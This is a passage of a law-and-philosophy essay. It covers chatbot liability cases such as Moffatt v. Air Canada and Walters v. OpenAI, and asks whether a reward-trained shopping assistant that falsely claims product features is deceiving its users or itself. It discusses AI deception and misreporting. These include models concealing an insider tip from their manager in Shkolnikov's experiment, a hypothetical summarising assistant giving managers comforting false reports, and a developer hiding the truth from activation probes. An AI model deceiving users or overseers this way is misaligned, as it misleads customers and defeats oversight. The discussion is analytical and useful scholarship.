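Boonen had foreseen that the orders might run out, but he thought a sale at 10 bitcoin unlikely and hadn't considered in any detail how one might happen. He chose the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected occurred. The morning after the trades, he emailed Quoine with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". The majority thought a man who had planned to exploit such a mistake wouldn't have reacted like that. They accepted that his price was opportunistic but found no sinister intent, and held that Quoine had broken its contract by cancelling the trades.

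Even if Boonen had known of the mistake, Quoine might still have lost. The court relied on *Smith v Hughes*, an English case from 1871 in which a farmer sold new oats to a racehorse trainer who said he had thought they were old. A seller who fails to correct a buyer's false belief about the goods hasn't committed fraud, and the sale stands. The shopping assistant's customer is in a stronger position than the trainer, because the assistant told her that the product had the feature.

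### From a fixed price to a trained answer

Boonen chose one number and could explain to a court why. The judges could ask why he had programmed the software to produce its output. Nobody can answer the same question about the shopping assistant's "yes", because the developer chose only a reward, and training produced the response.

Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, but chance does not explain the difference. A developer can turn the randomness off, and the assistant will then answer the same question in the same way every time. It would be deterministic by the court's definition, even though nobody had decided on any of its answers. The majority assumed that a deterministic program does exactly what its programmer programmed it to do. This was true of Boonen's program because he wrote its rules, but a trained model can give repeatable answers without anyone having written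 the rules it follows.

The majority's test also requires that *only* a mistaken person would accept the program's offer. A price of 250 times the market rate might qualify. But a customer who believes the assistant's "yes" is sometimes right, so a court would have to apply the test only to answers that contradict the product table. The judges wrote, however, that programmers "are not expected to be prophets", so a programmer needs to have known only the type of mistake, not its details.

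Their rule about later knowledge is easier to apply to a trained model. Staff who read the transcripts after release, and leave the assistant running to profit from its false claims, are in the same position as the trader who discovers a mistake and lets his program run. A court would then have to look beyond the person who set the reward to whoever could have changed or withdrawn the model. In a laboratory these may be different people, a complication that didn't arise with Boonen.

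The Singapore Court of Appeal also treats a person who shuts his eyes to the obvious as actually knowing it. A court could therefore find that a developer who avoided checking the transcripts knew about the false answers.

### Companies answer for their chatbots

Most people who complain about a chatbot don't need to prove what anyone knew. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers could claim the reduction after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page where the airline ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights and applied for a partial refund, which the airline refused.

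In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission". In his view, the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

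Moffatt's claim of negligent misrepresentation required a duty of care, a false or misleading statement, a lack of reasonable care, reasonable reliance on the statement and a resulting loss. Rivers found all of these and awarded damages of $650.88, plus interest and fees. Nobody at Air Canada had to know what the chatbot had said, let alone intend it. Rivers needed little evidence to find carelessness. Air Canada provided no information about the nature of its chatbot, and Rivers faulted it for not explaining why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

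The Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, reached a similar result in May 2026. Aesthetify, a beauty treatment company, had a chatbot on its website to answer questions and book appointments. The case text published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer organisation that sued, records that on 3 April 2025 someone asked the chatbot whether the company's two doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It said they were and offered to make an appointment. The court ordered an end to the false claims. According to the law firm Härting's *A chatbot gone astray*, the court treated the chatbot's answers as the conduct of the business that used it.

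DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) adds that the chatbot's training data made no difference, and that the court rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party. DLA Piper says the doctors, who manage the company, were held responsible, whereas CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) names the company as the defendant. The court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, and CMS listed the judgment as not yet final in June 2026.

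The German claim was for an order to stop a misleading commercial practice, and such an order doesn't require the business to have intended anything. Neither decision settles whether the company asserted what its chatbot wrote, in the sense that matters for lying, because a business can be liable without having said anything, as a shop can be for a wet floor.

DLA Piper reports that a 2025 California law stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm wasn't foreseeable. A court can apply this law without finding that anyone meant to cause the harm.

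### Does knowing that a model errs mean knowing that a statement is false?

Defamation law sometimes does require knowledge. In May 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. It first replied that it couldn't open his link, but when he tried again it invented an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled the group's money. Riehl established within an hour and a half that this was false. Walters sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for the company without a trial.

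Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) gives the judge's three grounds for ruling in OpenAI's favour. A reader in Riehl's position, who had seen the warnings and knew that ChatGPT invents things, couldn't have taken the output as fact. Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault. He also admitted he had suffered no damage.

Because Walters was a public figure, he had to prove "actual malice", which means knowing that a statement is false or being aware that it probably is. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) reports that his lawyers compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who admits to not knowing whether a story is true and tells it anyway. Such a gossip would have the state of mind that Carson's definition of deception requires, since he doesn't believe the story. But he knows what story he is telling, whereas OpenAI argued, in a passage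 quoted by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), that nobody there had been aware of the output before Riehl saw it.

The judge agreed that general awareness of errors wasn't enough. According to AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), she required evidence that OpenAI knew "the specific challenged output itself" was probably false. She also rejected the argument that OpenAI was negligent in releasing a chatbot it knew would make things up. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (Goldman, 2025) quotes her as saying that this argument would impose strict liability, because a developer would be liable for every mistake however much care it took.

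This is sensible for scattered errors, but it is less clear how the judge would have treated evidence about a particular kind of output. If OpenAI's own tests had shown that ChatGPT usually invents a summary when it can't open a document, the company could have known that Riehl's summary was probably false before anyone read it. Walters produced no such evidence. A developer who knows that her assistant claims features the product tables list as absent has better grounds for thinking a particular answer false than Walters showed OpenAI had, so she can take little comfort from the decision.

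*Quoine* seems more generous to someone in Walters' position, because knowledge of a type of mistake can be enough. But the Singapore judges were deciding when a mistake undoes a contract, while the Georgia court was applying a standard meant to make it hard for public figures to win damages for defamation.

OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors also counted heavily in its favour, and Walters didn't challenge the company's expert on this. Goldman takes the decision to imply that such efforts rule out actual malice. That can't be right about what a company knows, because it could halve its errors and still know exactly where the rest are. Goldman also warns that a case this weak offers only limited guidance. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, doubts that warnings will keep their force as people come to trust chatbots more.

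### When the company's knowledge is divided

Boonen was a director of B2C2 and wrote the code himself, so the Singapore court could treat his state of mind as the company's. When an engineer and a manager know different things, courts need a rule for deciding what the company knew or intended.

English law traditionally uses the directing-mind rule, under which a company has a given state of mind only if someone senior enough to count as the company itself has it. In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass*, a House of Lords case from the early 1970s, a shop advertised washing powder at a reduced price when only full-price packets were on the shelf, and the shop's manager had failed to check. The judges regarded the manager as someone other than Tesco, so Tesco escaped conviction by blaming him.

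Under this rule, an engineer could read thousands of false answers without the law treating her laboratory as knowing about any of them. The rule is easier on large companies, whose directors are furthest from the details, and it gives directors a reason not to ask about them. In 2023 the British Parliament widened the rule for fraud and other economic crimes, so that a senior manager's offence can also be the company's. A prosecutor still has to find an individual with the guilty state of mind.

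In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to combine what different employees knew when deciding what the bank knew. On 31 occasions, a customer had withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than that amount. The bank was legally required to report these withdrawals but didn't. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting rules, and others knew the remaining parts, then the bank knew them all. The appeals court approved this instruction, reasoning that a company shouldn't escape liability because it had divided the work in a way that left no single employee knowing all the rules.

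The crime also required the bank to have broken the rules wilfully, and adding up what employees knew wasn't enough to prove that. The jury had to consider whether the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its duties. Later courts have resisted extending the doctrine. In 2010 another federal appeals court refused to let the government combine pieces of innocent knowledge held by different employees to prove that a contractor had knowingly made false claims.

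This limit makes sense, because facts can be combined in a way that aims can't. If one employee knows that the television is 4K and another knows that the assistant calls it 8K, the laboratory has enough information to work out that the claim is false. But one employee's wish for higher ratings and another's knowledge that false answers raise them don't add up to an aim of misleading customers, any more than the three votes on releasing the assistant did.

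### Reading intention from a system

Elise Bant, a law professor at the University of Western Australia, has proposed a model called systems intentionality, which doesn't require a court to find a guilty individual. On this model, a company shows its intentions through its systems of conduct, policies and practices. Companies set up systems to get things done, so a court can work out what a company is trying to do from how its systems operate. For example, if a bank's software keeps charging advice fees to customers who have died, and the bank leaves it running after relatives complain, a court could conclude that the bank means to collect those fees, even if no director decided to charge them.

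A reward system fits this description well. When a laboratory first starts rewarding customer satisfaction, the system shows that the laboratory intends to please customers, and any false answers may be an accident. An internal audit might then find that the assistant affirms most of the features that the product tables list as absent. If the laboratory discusses the audit but keeps the reward, trains the next version on it and continues to use the resulting ratings to set sales targets, the false answers become part of how the system is known to work. On Bant's model, a court would then have good reason to find that the laboratory intends them, even if each person involved was only renewing something a colleague had set up.

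The inference is weaker if the laboratory only kept the reward. It might have done so because the reward improves most answers and nobody has found a replacement, in which case the false answers could still be a foreseen side effect. The inference would be stronger if the laboratory had rewritten its tests so that they no longer detected the false answers. Keeping the reward for a year would also be much stronger evidence than keeping it for a weekend while investigating.

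Bant's model is most useful as a guide to evidence. A court can read records of reward definitions, audit results and release decisions more easily than it can reconstruct what forty people were thinking. But it would still have to decide whether those records show that the laboratory used the false answers or merely tolerated them.

In *Employed Algorithms* (2023), Mihailis Diamantis, an American law professor, argues that the law should treat some algorithms as a company's employees. In his sense, a company "employs" an algorithm if it substantially controls the algorithm and substantially benefits from it. The company would then be liable for harm the algorithm causes, as if a human employee had caused it. He warns that otherwise companies could reduce their liability by replacing people with software.

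Treating a chatbot as an employee would work well for claims like Moffatt's, although it could be hard to say who the employer is when a laboratory trains the model and an airline uses it. It would help less with fraud. When a salesman lies to a customer, the intention is his, and the law attributes it to his employer. Calling the shopping assistant an employee would give the law an intention to attribute only if the model can intend things.

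### Legal intent and actual intention

Perhaps the law doesn't need to find an actual state of mind. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that the law uses intent to allocate responsibility, not to describe what is in someone's mind. They point to *Lucy v. Zehmer*, in which a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later claimed he was joking. The court held him to it because his words and conduct had reasonably seemed serious. Likewise, American statutes allow programs to make contracts that no human reviews. Gervais and Nay say the necessary intent comes from the decision to use the program for business.

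They would therefore let courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, and then attribute that conduct to the people or companies behind the system. The system wouldn't need to be conscious or have legal rights. They reject both the view that an AI system's behaviour has no bearing on intent because the system has no mind, and the view that the system should become a legal person.

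Their account fits contracts better than deception. They stress that criminal courts infer intent from circumstances because nobody can observe it directly. But those courts are still trying to find out what the person intended, just as a doctor who infers a broken bone from swelling and pain is trying to find out whether the bone is broken. The judges in *Quoine* used indirect evidence, such as Boonen's email, to work out what he had been thinking. The Georgia judge also wanted evidence of what people at OpenAI were aware of. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, by contrast, the court could enforce the sale even if the man had been joking.

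If a court finds that a laboratory intended to mislead its users, the philosophical value of that finding will depend on the rule the court used to attribute the intention. A finding that a director planned the false answers would be evidence of an intention in the ordinary sense. A finding based on a reward system that the laboratory kept in place would persuade only someone who already thinks that an organisation can have intentions of this kind. If the court simply imputed the intent because someone ought to be held liable, its finding would be no evidence that anyone had it.

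A ruling that doesn't mention intention leaves open whether the company meant to mislead. Rivers didn't have to decide whether anyone at Air Canada wanted passengers to believe the wrong refund rule, so his decision would have been the same whether the error was deliberate or an oversight. The Georgia court did consider what OpenAI knew, but Loeb & Loeb note that a public figure has to prove actual malice by "clear and convincing evidence". A company can therefore win such a case even if it probably knew the statement was false.

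## If the developer intends the misrepresentation, can the model still be deceiving itself?

A model that carries the truth and states the opposite looks rather like a person in denial. But if a developer trained it to do this on purpose, it is natural to reply that nobody is in denial and that the developer is simply deceiving people. The reply has this structure:

1. Self-deception requires an intention to deceive.
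2. The only intention to deceive in this case is the developer's.
3. In self-deception, the one who intends the deception is also the one deceived.
4. The developer and the model are distinct.
5. So the model is not deceiving itself.

We can call this the reclassification argument, since it moves the case from self-deception to one party deceiving another. If the first four claims are true, the last one follows. It doesn't follow that the developer has deceived anyone, because that also requires somebody to end up with the false belief she intended.

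### Does self-deception need an intention?

People usually deceive one another on purpose, and many philosophers have modelled self-deception on this. In what *A functional analysis of self-deception* calls the traditional approach, intention also distinguishes self-deception from similar failings, such as being foolish or mistaken.

Mele (1997), in *Real self-deception*, rejects the comparison. In one of his examples, a journal has rejected an article by Don. Don hopes the rejection was a mistake, reads the referees' comments and decides the referees missed a subtle point. A few weeks later he rereads the comments in a calmer mood and sees that the referees were right. Don's hope made him read the comments less fairly the first time, but he did not start out believing the rejection was fair and then try to believe otherwise.

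According to Mele, someone deceives himself in acquiring a belief if the belief is false, his motives bias how he treats the evidence, this biased treatment leads to the belief in the normal way, and the evidence he has supports the opposite. None of these conditions concerns anyone else's intentions. Suppose a firm sells a slimming tea it knows is useless. One customer badly wants it to work, so she weighs herself only on good days and skips the bad reviews. The firm is deceiving her, and she is also deceiving herself. So on a deflationary account like Mele's, a developer's intention doesn't settle whether the model is deceiving itself.

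The shopping assistant might still fail the condition about motives. Even if its internal representation has drifted towards the false answer, the drift need not come from a motive of its own. Many biases are "cold", meaning that no motive causes them. For example, people overestimate how many English words begin with "r", compared with words that have it in third place, because words that begin with "r" come to mind more easily. Reward training could leave a cold bias like this in a model.

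An experiment by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, which Mele describes, suggests how to tell the two apart. She gave 75 women and 86 men an article claiming that caffeine caused a disease in women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, while among the men the heavy consumers were slightly more convinced. Everyone had read the same article, so the women who consumed a lot probably doubted it because they had more to lose if it was true. In a study where the reported danger was modest, the difference between the two groups of women disappeared.

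Researchers could similarly show an assistant the same product table twice, once with a customer who hopes the television has 8K and once with a customer who hopes it doesn't, perhaps because she wants to keep her old set. If the assistant's internal representation of the table shifted each time towards the answer the customer hoped for, the bias would look motivated. If it shifted towards "yes" both times, the bias would look cold rather than motivated. None of the experiments on the shopping assistant made this comparison.

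### Can both of them intend it?

A developer and her model could both intend the same deception, just as a manager and a salesman can agree to mislead a customer. The reclassification argument therefore also requires separate evidence that only the developer intends it.

According to Dung (2025), in *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, a system can deceive only if it can produce false beliefs in others to achieve its own goals. A model that only serves its developer's goals would fail this test, and the developer would be the only candidate for deceiver. Systems that pass can still differ, for example in how skilfully they deceive or how inclined they are to do it.

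Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, sets two conditions for showing that a model started a deception itself. The model must prefer the false answer partly because it will mislead the listener, and the deceptive objective must be attributable to the model independently of the deceptive behaviour. He compares a model without such an objective to a person who reads out a misleading script on instruction. The listener may be deceived, but the plan came from whoever wrote the script. His definition of deceit is looser, though. The objective can come from outside as long as the system intends to mislead, so a model could be deceitful while pursuing a goal its developer gave it.

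Shkolnikov tested two openly available models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, in a simulated trading firm. The model plays a trading system called Alpha, which has received an illegal tip and traded on it. Its manager, Amy, then asks whether it had inside information. Shkolnikov compared the probabilities the model gave to the honest and the concealing answers before it produced either. Gemma's preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher, and Qwen's 13 points higher, when the prompt said that Amy didn't know about the tip than when she already knew. So the models' preferences depended on whether there was anyone to mislead. However, the effect was much larger for some wordings of the question than for others. For Gemma, it was 59 points with positively framed questions and 8 with negatively framed ones.

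It was harder to find out whose goal the concealment served. Concealment rose when Alpha was instructed to maximise returns, but it also rose a little when concealment would forfeit the gains, so the model wasn't simply pursuing the goal in the prompt. This comparison was exploratory, and the models didn't reliably identify which answer would be profitable. In another test, the prompt gave Alpha a goal and a reason to hide the tip, and some versions also included a tactic for hiding it. Including the tactic raised the preference for concealment by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. Shkolnikov concludes that no experiment he knows of has shown a deceptive objective to be the model's own.

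His standard may be too strict, though. He counts training as an outside source, and a model's behaviour comes from its training and its inputs, so it seems no current model could meet it. People get their goals from their genes, their parents and society, and we still call those goals theirs. Whether the model now pursues a goal without help seems more important than where the goal came from.

To separate the developer's goal from the model's, researchers would need situations where the two lead to different answers. Suppose a developer wants to clear a stock of cheap televisions, and rewards customer approval because satisfied customers tend to buy. A customer would be delighted to hear that an expensive set has a feature it lacks. If the assistant tells her it has the feature, it is pursuing approval at the expense of what the developer wanted. This might still be only a habit that training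 selected. It would look more like a goal if the assistant changed its methods when they stopped winning approval, and kept seeking approval after researchers had removed any instructions to do so. Shkolnikov agrees that if a model drops an objective when its prompt and surrounding software are removed, the objective came from them. But he warns that carrying on proves little by itself, because a model with no objective also keeps producing text until something stops it.

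Even a model with a clear goal of its own might be deceiving only its users. To deceive *itself* intentionally, it would have to aim to make itself believe something false. An assistant that keeps notes between conversations could do this by falsely writing "this set has 8K" so that it would later rely on the note. Mele describes a similar case, in which a forgetful prankster, Ike, falsely writes in his diary that he was brilliant in class and counts on believing it later. But nothing in the shopping experiments suggests that the assistant aimed to mislead itself, so the claim that only the developer intends the deception is probably true there.

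### When does an implanted tendency become one's own?

Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, gives a demanding version of the view that self-deceivers must intend their own deception. He imagines Carlos, who has failed his driving test twice and whose instructor is discouraging. Carlos knows that he will probably fail again. The thought is painful, so he dwells on his charm and on knowing the examiner until he believes that he will pass. He intends to produce this belief. He also remains aware that the evidence is against him, because that awareness motivates him to continue. Davidson thinks that Carlos can hold both attitudes only if some boundary in his mind keeps them apart.

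The self-deceiver must therefore have intentionally helped to cause his own error. Doing something on purpose that leads to a false belief isn't enough, or anyone who believed a false newspaper report would be self-deceived. Davidson says that the man who writes the wrong date in his diary in order to miss a meeting isn't a pure case either, because once he has forgotten his intention, it no longer sustains the belief.

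A hypnotist makes a woman believe that her brother, who is gravely ill, is recovering. The hypnotist has deceived her, but she hasn't deceived herself, because she played no part in forming the belief. Now suppose he implants only a tendency for her attention to shift whenever she thinks of the illness. On Davidson's account she still isn't deceiving herself, as long as the shift is involuntary. Mele might disagree, since he allows that a wife can deceive herself about her husband's affair partly because her attention keeps shifting away from unpleasant thoughts. Then the hospital calls, and she doesn't answer because she wants to go on believing that her brother is getting better. Even Davidson should now say that she is deceiving herself, because she decided to ignore the call, although she would never have started without the hypnotist.

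A man grows up in a family that denies his father drank. As a child, he believes his parents and has no way to check. If other people are the sole or main cause of someone's belief, they have deceived him, perhaps without meaning to, and if he has no access to the contrary evidence, his belief is merely false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) makes a similar point about groups whose members share a comforting belief. At forty, the man finds his father's hospital letters in a drawer. He reads one, decides that "liver trouble" could mean anything, and puts the others back so that he can keep believing his father didn't drink. His parents gave him both the belief and the wish to protect it, but he is now protecting it himself by avoiding the evidence.

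By contrast, a man who fears bad news from a clinic might ask his friend to collect his post and throw away anything with the clinic's name on it. The friend does all the hiding, but the man both intends the deception and is misled by it, so he meets the same-agent condition. Wehofsits (2023), in *The relationship between self-deception and other-deception*, complains that recent philosophers have largely ignored how the two kinds of deception interact. They interact here because the man can deceive himself only with his friend's help.

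These cases suggest that a tendency to avoid the truth becomes a person's own, whoever planted it, when she uses it to protect something she cares about, adapts it to new threats, and would give it up if she stopped caring. So the fact that a developer planted a tendency in a model doesn't by itself show that the tendency isn't the model's own.

Reward training is a bit like the hypnotist's work, because it changes a model that already had different habits. It is also a bit like an upbringing, because the change is permanent and affects the model's responses to every customer. It isn't like asking a friend for help, because the training isn't done at the model's request.

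One could look for signs of ownership by letting the assistant choose whether to open a specification sheet before it answers. An assistant that merely has a habit of saying "yes" has no particular reason to leave the sheet closed. If the assistant opens the sheet when good news is likely and leaves it closed when bad news is likely, even though opening it has no downside, it would be doing roughly what the man did with the letters. Davidson would want more, since he held that a machine's sensible answers don't show that it means anything by them. To mean something, it would need a history of dealing with people and with objects in the world. On his view, a chatbot that has learned only from text probably has no beliefs, and so can't be deceived by itself or anyone else.

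### Who ends up misled?

In the simplest case, only the customers are misled. The assistant's representation of the table stays accurate, but the developer wants customers to believe the false answer, and they do. The developer has then used the assistant to deceive them, as a butcher might use rigged scales.

In other cases training also changes the model's representation, so that the model itself represents the falsehood as true. If the developer wanted this and the representation amounts to a belief, she has deceived the model. The researchers who fine-tuned models to accept false facts in the prompt came closest to doing this. More often a developer would want to mislead only the customers, and the change in the model would be a side effect. Mele points out that "deceive" also has a weaker sense, which is just to cause someone to believe something false. He once told his son that some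 keys were on his desk, wrongly thinking they were, and so deceived him in this sense. A developer who unintentionally changes what her model represents has deceived it only in this weaker sense.

A developer might have a reason to make her model deceive itself deliberately. The biologist Robert Trivers suggested that self-deception evolved because people who know they are lying give themselves away, with shifty eyes or a croaky voice. Mele replies that an unconscious true belief might cause such signs too, so a person trying to deceive others would do better not to hold the true belief at all. Similarly, a developer who expected auditors to probe her model's activations would be less likely to be caught if the model no longer represented the truth.

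The hardest cases are those where the model's representation stays accurate but the model gives the false answer and appears sincere. Most accounts of self-deception require a false belief, but some don't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Audi replaces the false belief with a sincere avowal, so a self-deceiver can sincerely affirm something while unconsciously knowing better. The encyclopedia illustrates this kind of conflict with Ellen, who insists that she is doing well in biology but won't look at her test results and rushes off when her teacher wants to discuss them. Critics object that if Ellen knows the truth, she hardly seems deceived. Other philosophers answer that she is wrong about her own beliefs, because she believes she is failing but thinks she believes she is doing well.

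On Audi's view, the shopping assistant could be self-deceived if its false "yes" were sincere. But it is unclear what sincerity would be in a model that represents the opposite, since a lying salesman also represents the opposite of what he says. One possible sign of sincerity is that the model fails to recognise its own answer as false but would recognise the same answer as false from somebody else. The smaller of the Qwen3 models that gave China's official line came close to this, because it judged its answers much more accurately when they seemed to come from another model. That might be a failure of self-knowledge like Ellen's, or the model might just answer badly when challenged.

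Even if a probe can read the truth from a model's activations, it may be detecting something that the model never uses as a belief. Mele raises a similar doubt about an experiment from the 1970s, in which the psychologists Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim played people recordings of voices. Some people wrongly denied that a voice was their own while their skin responded as it does when people recognise themselves. Gur and Sackeim concluded that these people both believed and disbelieved that they were hearing themselves. Mele thinks the skin response may show only a sensitivity that falls short of belief, and adds that another team got similar results with the voices of acquaintances.

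| Situation | Who intends the deception | Who represents the truth | Who is misled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model answers falsely and its representation stays accurate | Developer | Developer and model | User | Deception of the user through an instrument |
| The developer deliberately makes the model represent the falsehood | Developer | Developer | Model and user | Deception of both, if the model has beliefs |
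| The model's representation changes as a side effect | Developer, but only towards the user | Developer | Model and user | Deception of the user; the model is misled unintentionally |
| The model sincerely avows what it represents as false | Perhaps only the developer | Model | User; the model only on some views | Self-deception by the model on a view like Audi's |
| The model skews its own reading because of something it wants | The model for Davidson; perhaps nobody for Mele | For Davidson, the model in part; for Mele, perhaps nobody | Model | Self-deception by the model, whatever the developer intended |

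In this table, a developer counts as representing the truth if she knows that answers of a certain kind are false, even if she has never seen the particular answer.

### Is the model part of the laboratory?

The reclassification argument also assumes that the deceiver and the model are distinct. An individual developer is plainly distinct from her model, but a laboratory might not be. If the laboratory is a single agent and the model is one of its parts, perhaps the laboratory is deceiving itself.

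This changes very little for the shopping assistant. The laboratory deceives itself only if it is misled too, and the customers who believe the false answers are outside it, however much we count as inside. A company that lies to the public through its press office isn't deceiving itself just because the press office belongs to it.

Suppose the laboratory trains a second assistant to summarise test results for its managers, and rewards it for summaries they like. The assistant reports that the shopping assistant rarely invents features, although the tests showed that it often does. The managers are relieved and stop asking. This second assistant works much more like a department of the laboratory than a product, and the laboratory is acting on a false view of its own tests. If the laboratory kept the reward because it preferred comforting summaries, a deflationist could call this self-deception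 by the laboratory. Davidson would also require that the laboratory had intended to end up reassured.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Trivers argued that something like this happened at NASA before the 1986 *Challenger* disaster. NASA had strong incentives to regard the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, called O-rings, as safe. Its safety unit mishandled data suggesting they weren't, and decision-makers didn't give a fair hearing to the staff who disagreed. Trivers compared those staff to parts of a mind that consciousness can't reach.

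Mele wonders whether people with multiple personalities, if there are any, deceive themselves or whether one personality deceives another. The same doubt applies to organisations. If the engineers hide the bad results from the managers, this looks like ordinary deception between colleagues. If each manager avoids the evidence for his own reasons, there are several self-deceived managers, and calling the laboratory self-deceived may be only shorthand for them. If the managers believe the summaries just because the assistant produced them, they are misinformed rather than self-deceived. The laboratory itself is self-deceived only if its own aims, working through its procedures, keep the evidence from the people who make the decisions.

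Hyska (2023), in *On Group Lies and Lying to Oneself*, describes a subtler way for an organisation to fool itself. She starts from Lackey's view that a group believes something if enough of its key members do, for reasons that fit together. Nearly all the board members of a drug company might have seen confidential tests showing that its opioid is dangerous when crushed, while each thinks the others haven't seen the tests and consider the drug safe. On this view, the company believes the drug is dangerous, but it may also believe that it believes the drug is safe. If a spokesperson who knows none of this tells the press that the drug is safe, the board members may not realise even afterwards that the company has contradicted its own belief.

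Hyska argues that a company could successfully lie to itself about its own beliefs, since it can be wrong about them. The beliefs would be in one part of the company, the statements in another and the intention perhaps somewhere else, much as in the psychoanalytic picture of a divided mind. A laboratory's summarising assistant could make the statements instead of a spokesperson. Everyone on the release committee might privately distrust the shopping assistant, read in the summary that the laboratory is confident in it, and conclude that the others trust it.

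A lie needs an intention to deceive, and here the company would have to have that intention. Hyska notes that this works only on theories on which a group can intend something that few or none of its members know about. She also doubts that Lackey can consistently adopt such a theory, because Lackey allows a group's attitudes and acts to be independent of its members' only where one person can authorise another to act for her, and nobody can intend something on someone else's behalf. Anyone who accepts such a theory because of how organisations function will find it hard to rule out self-deception in the model merely because it is a machine.

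A laboratory's self-deception doesn't make its summarising assistant self-deceived, any more than NASA's self-deception made its safety unit self-deceived. But it does affect whether the laboratory is lying when its managers tell customers that they know of no problem. Davidson discusses a columnist's claim that Ronald Reagan lied to himself about trading arms for hostages with Iran. If Reagan had lost all memory of the facts, Davidson says, he wouldn't have been lying when he denied them. But if he had fooled himself so that he could mislead investigators in good faith, he would have been using his future self as a messenger, and Davidson finds it hard to see any excuse in that. A laboratory that rewarded comforting summaries so that its managers could honestly deny knowing of a problem would have no better excuse.
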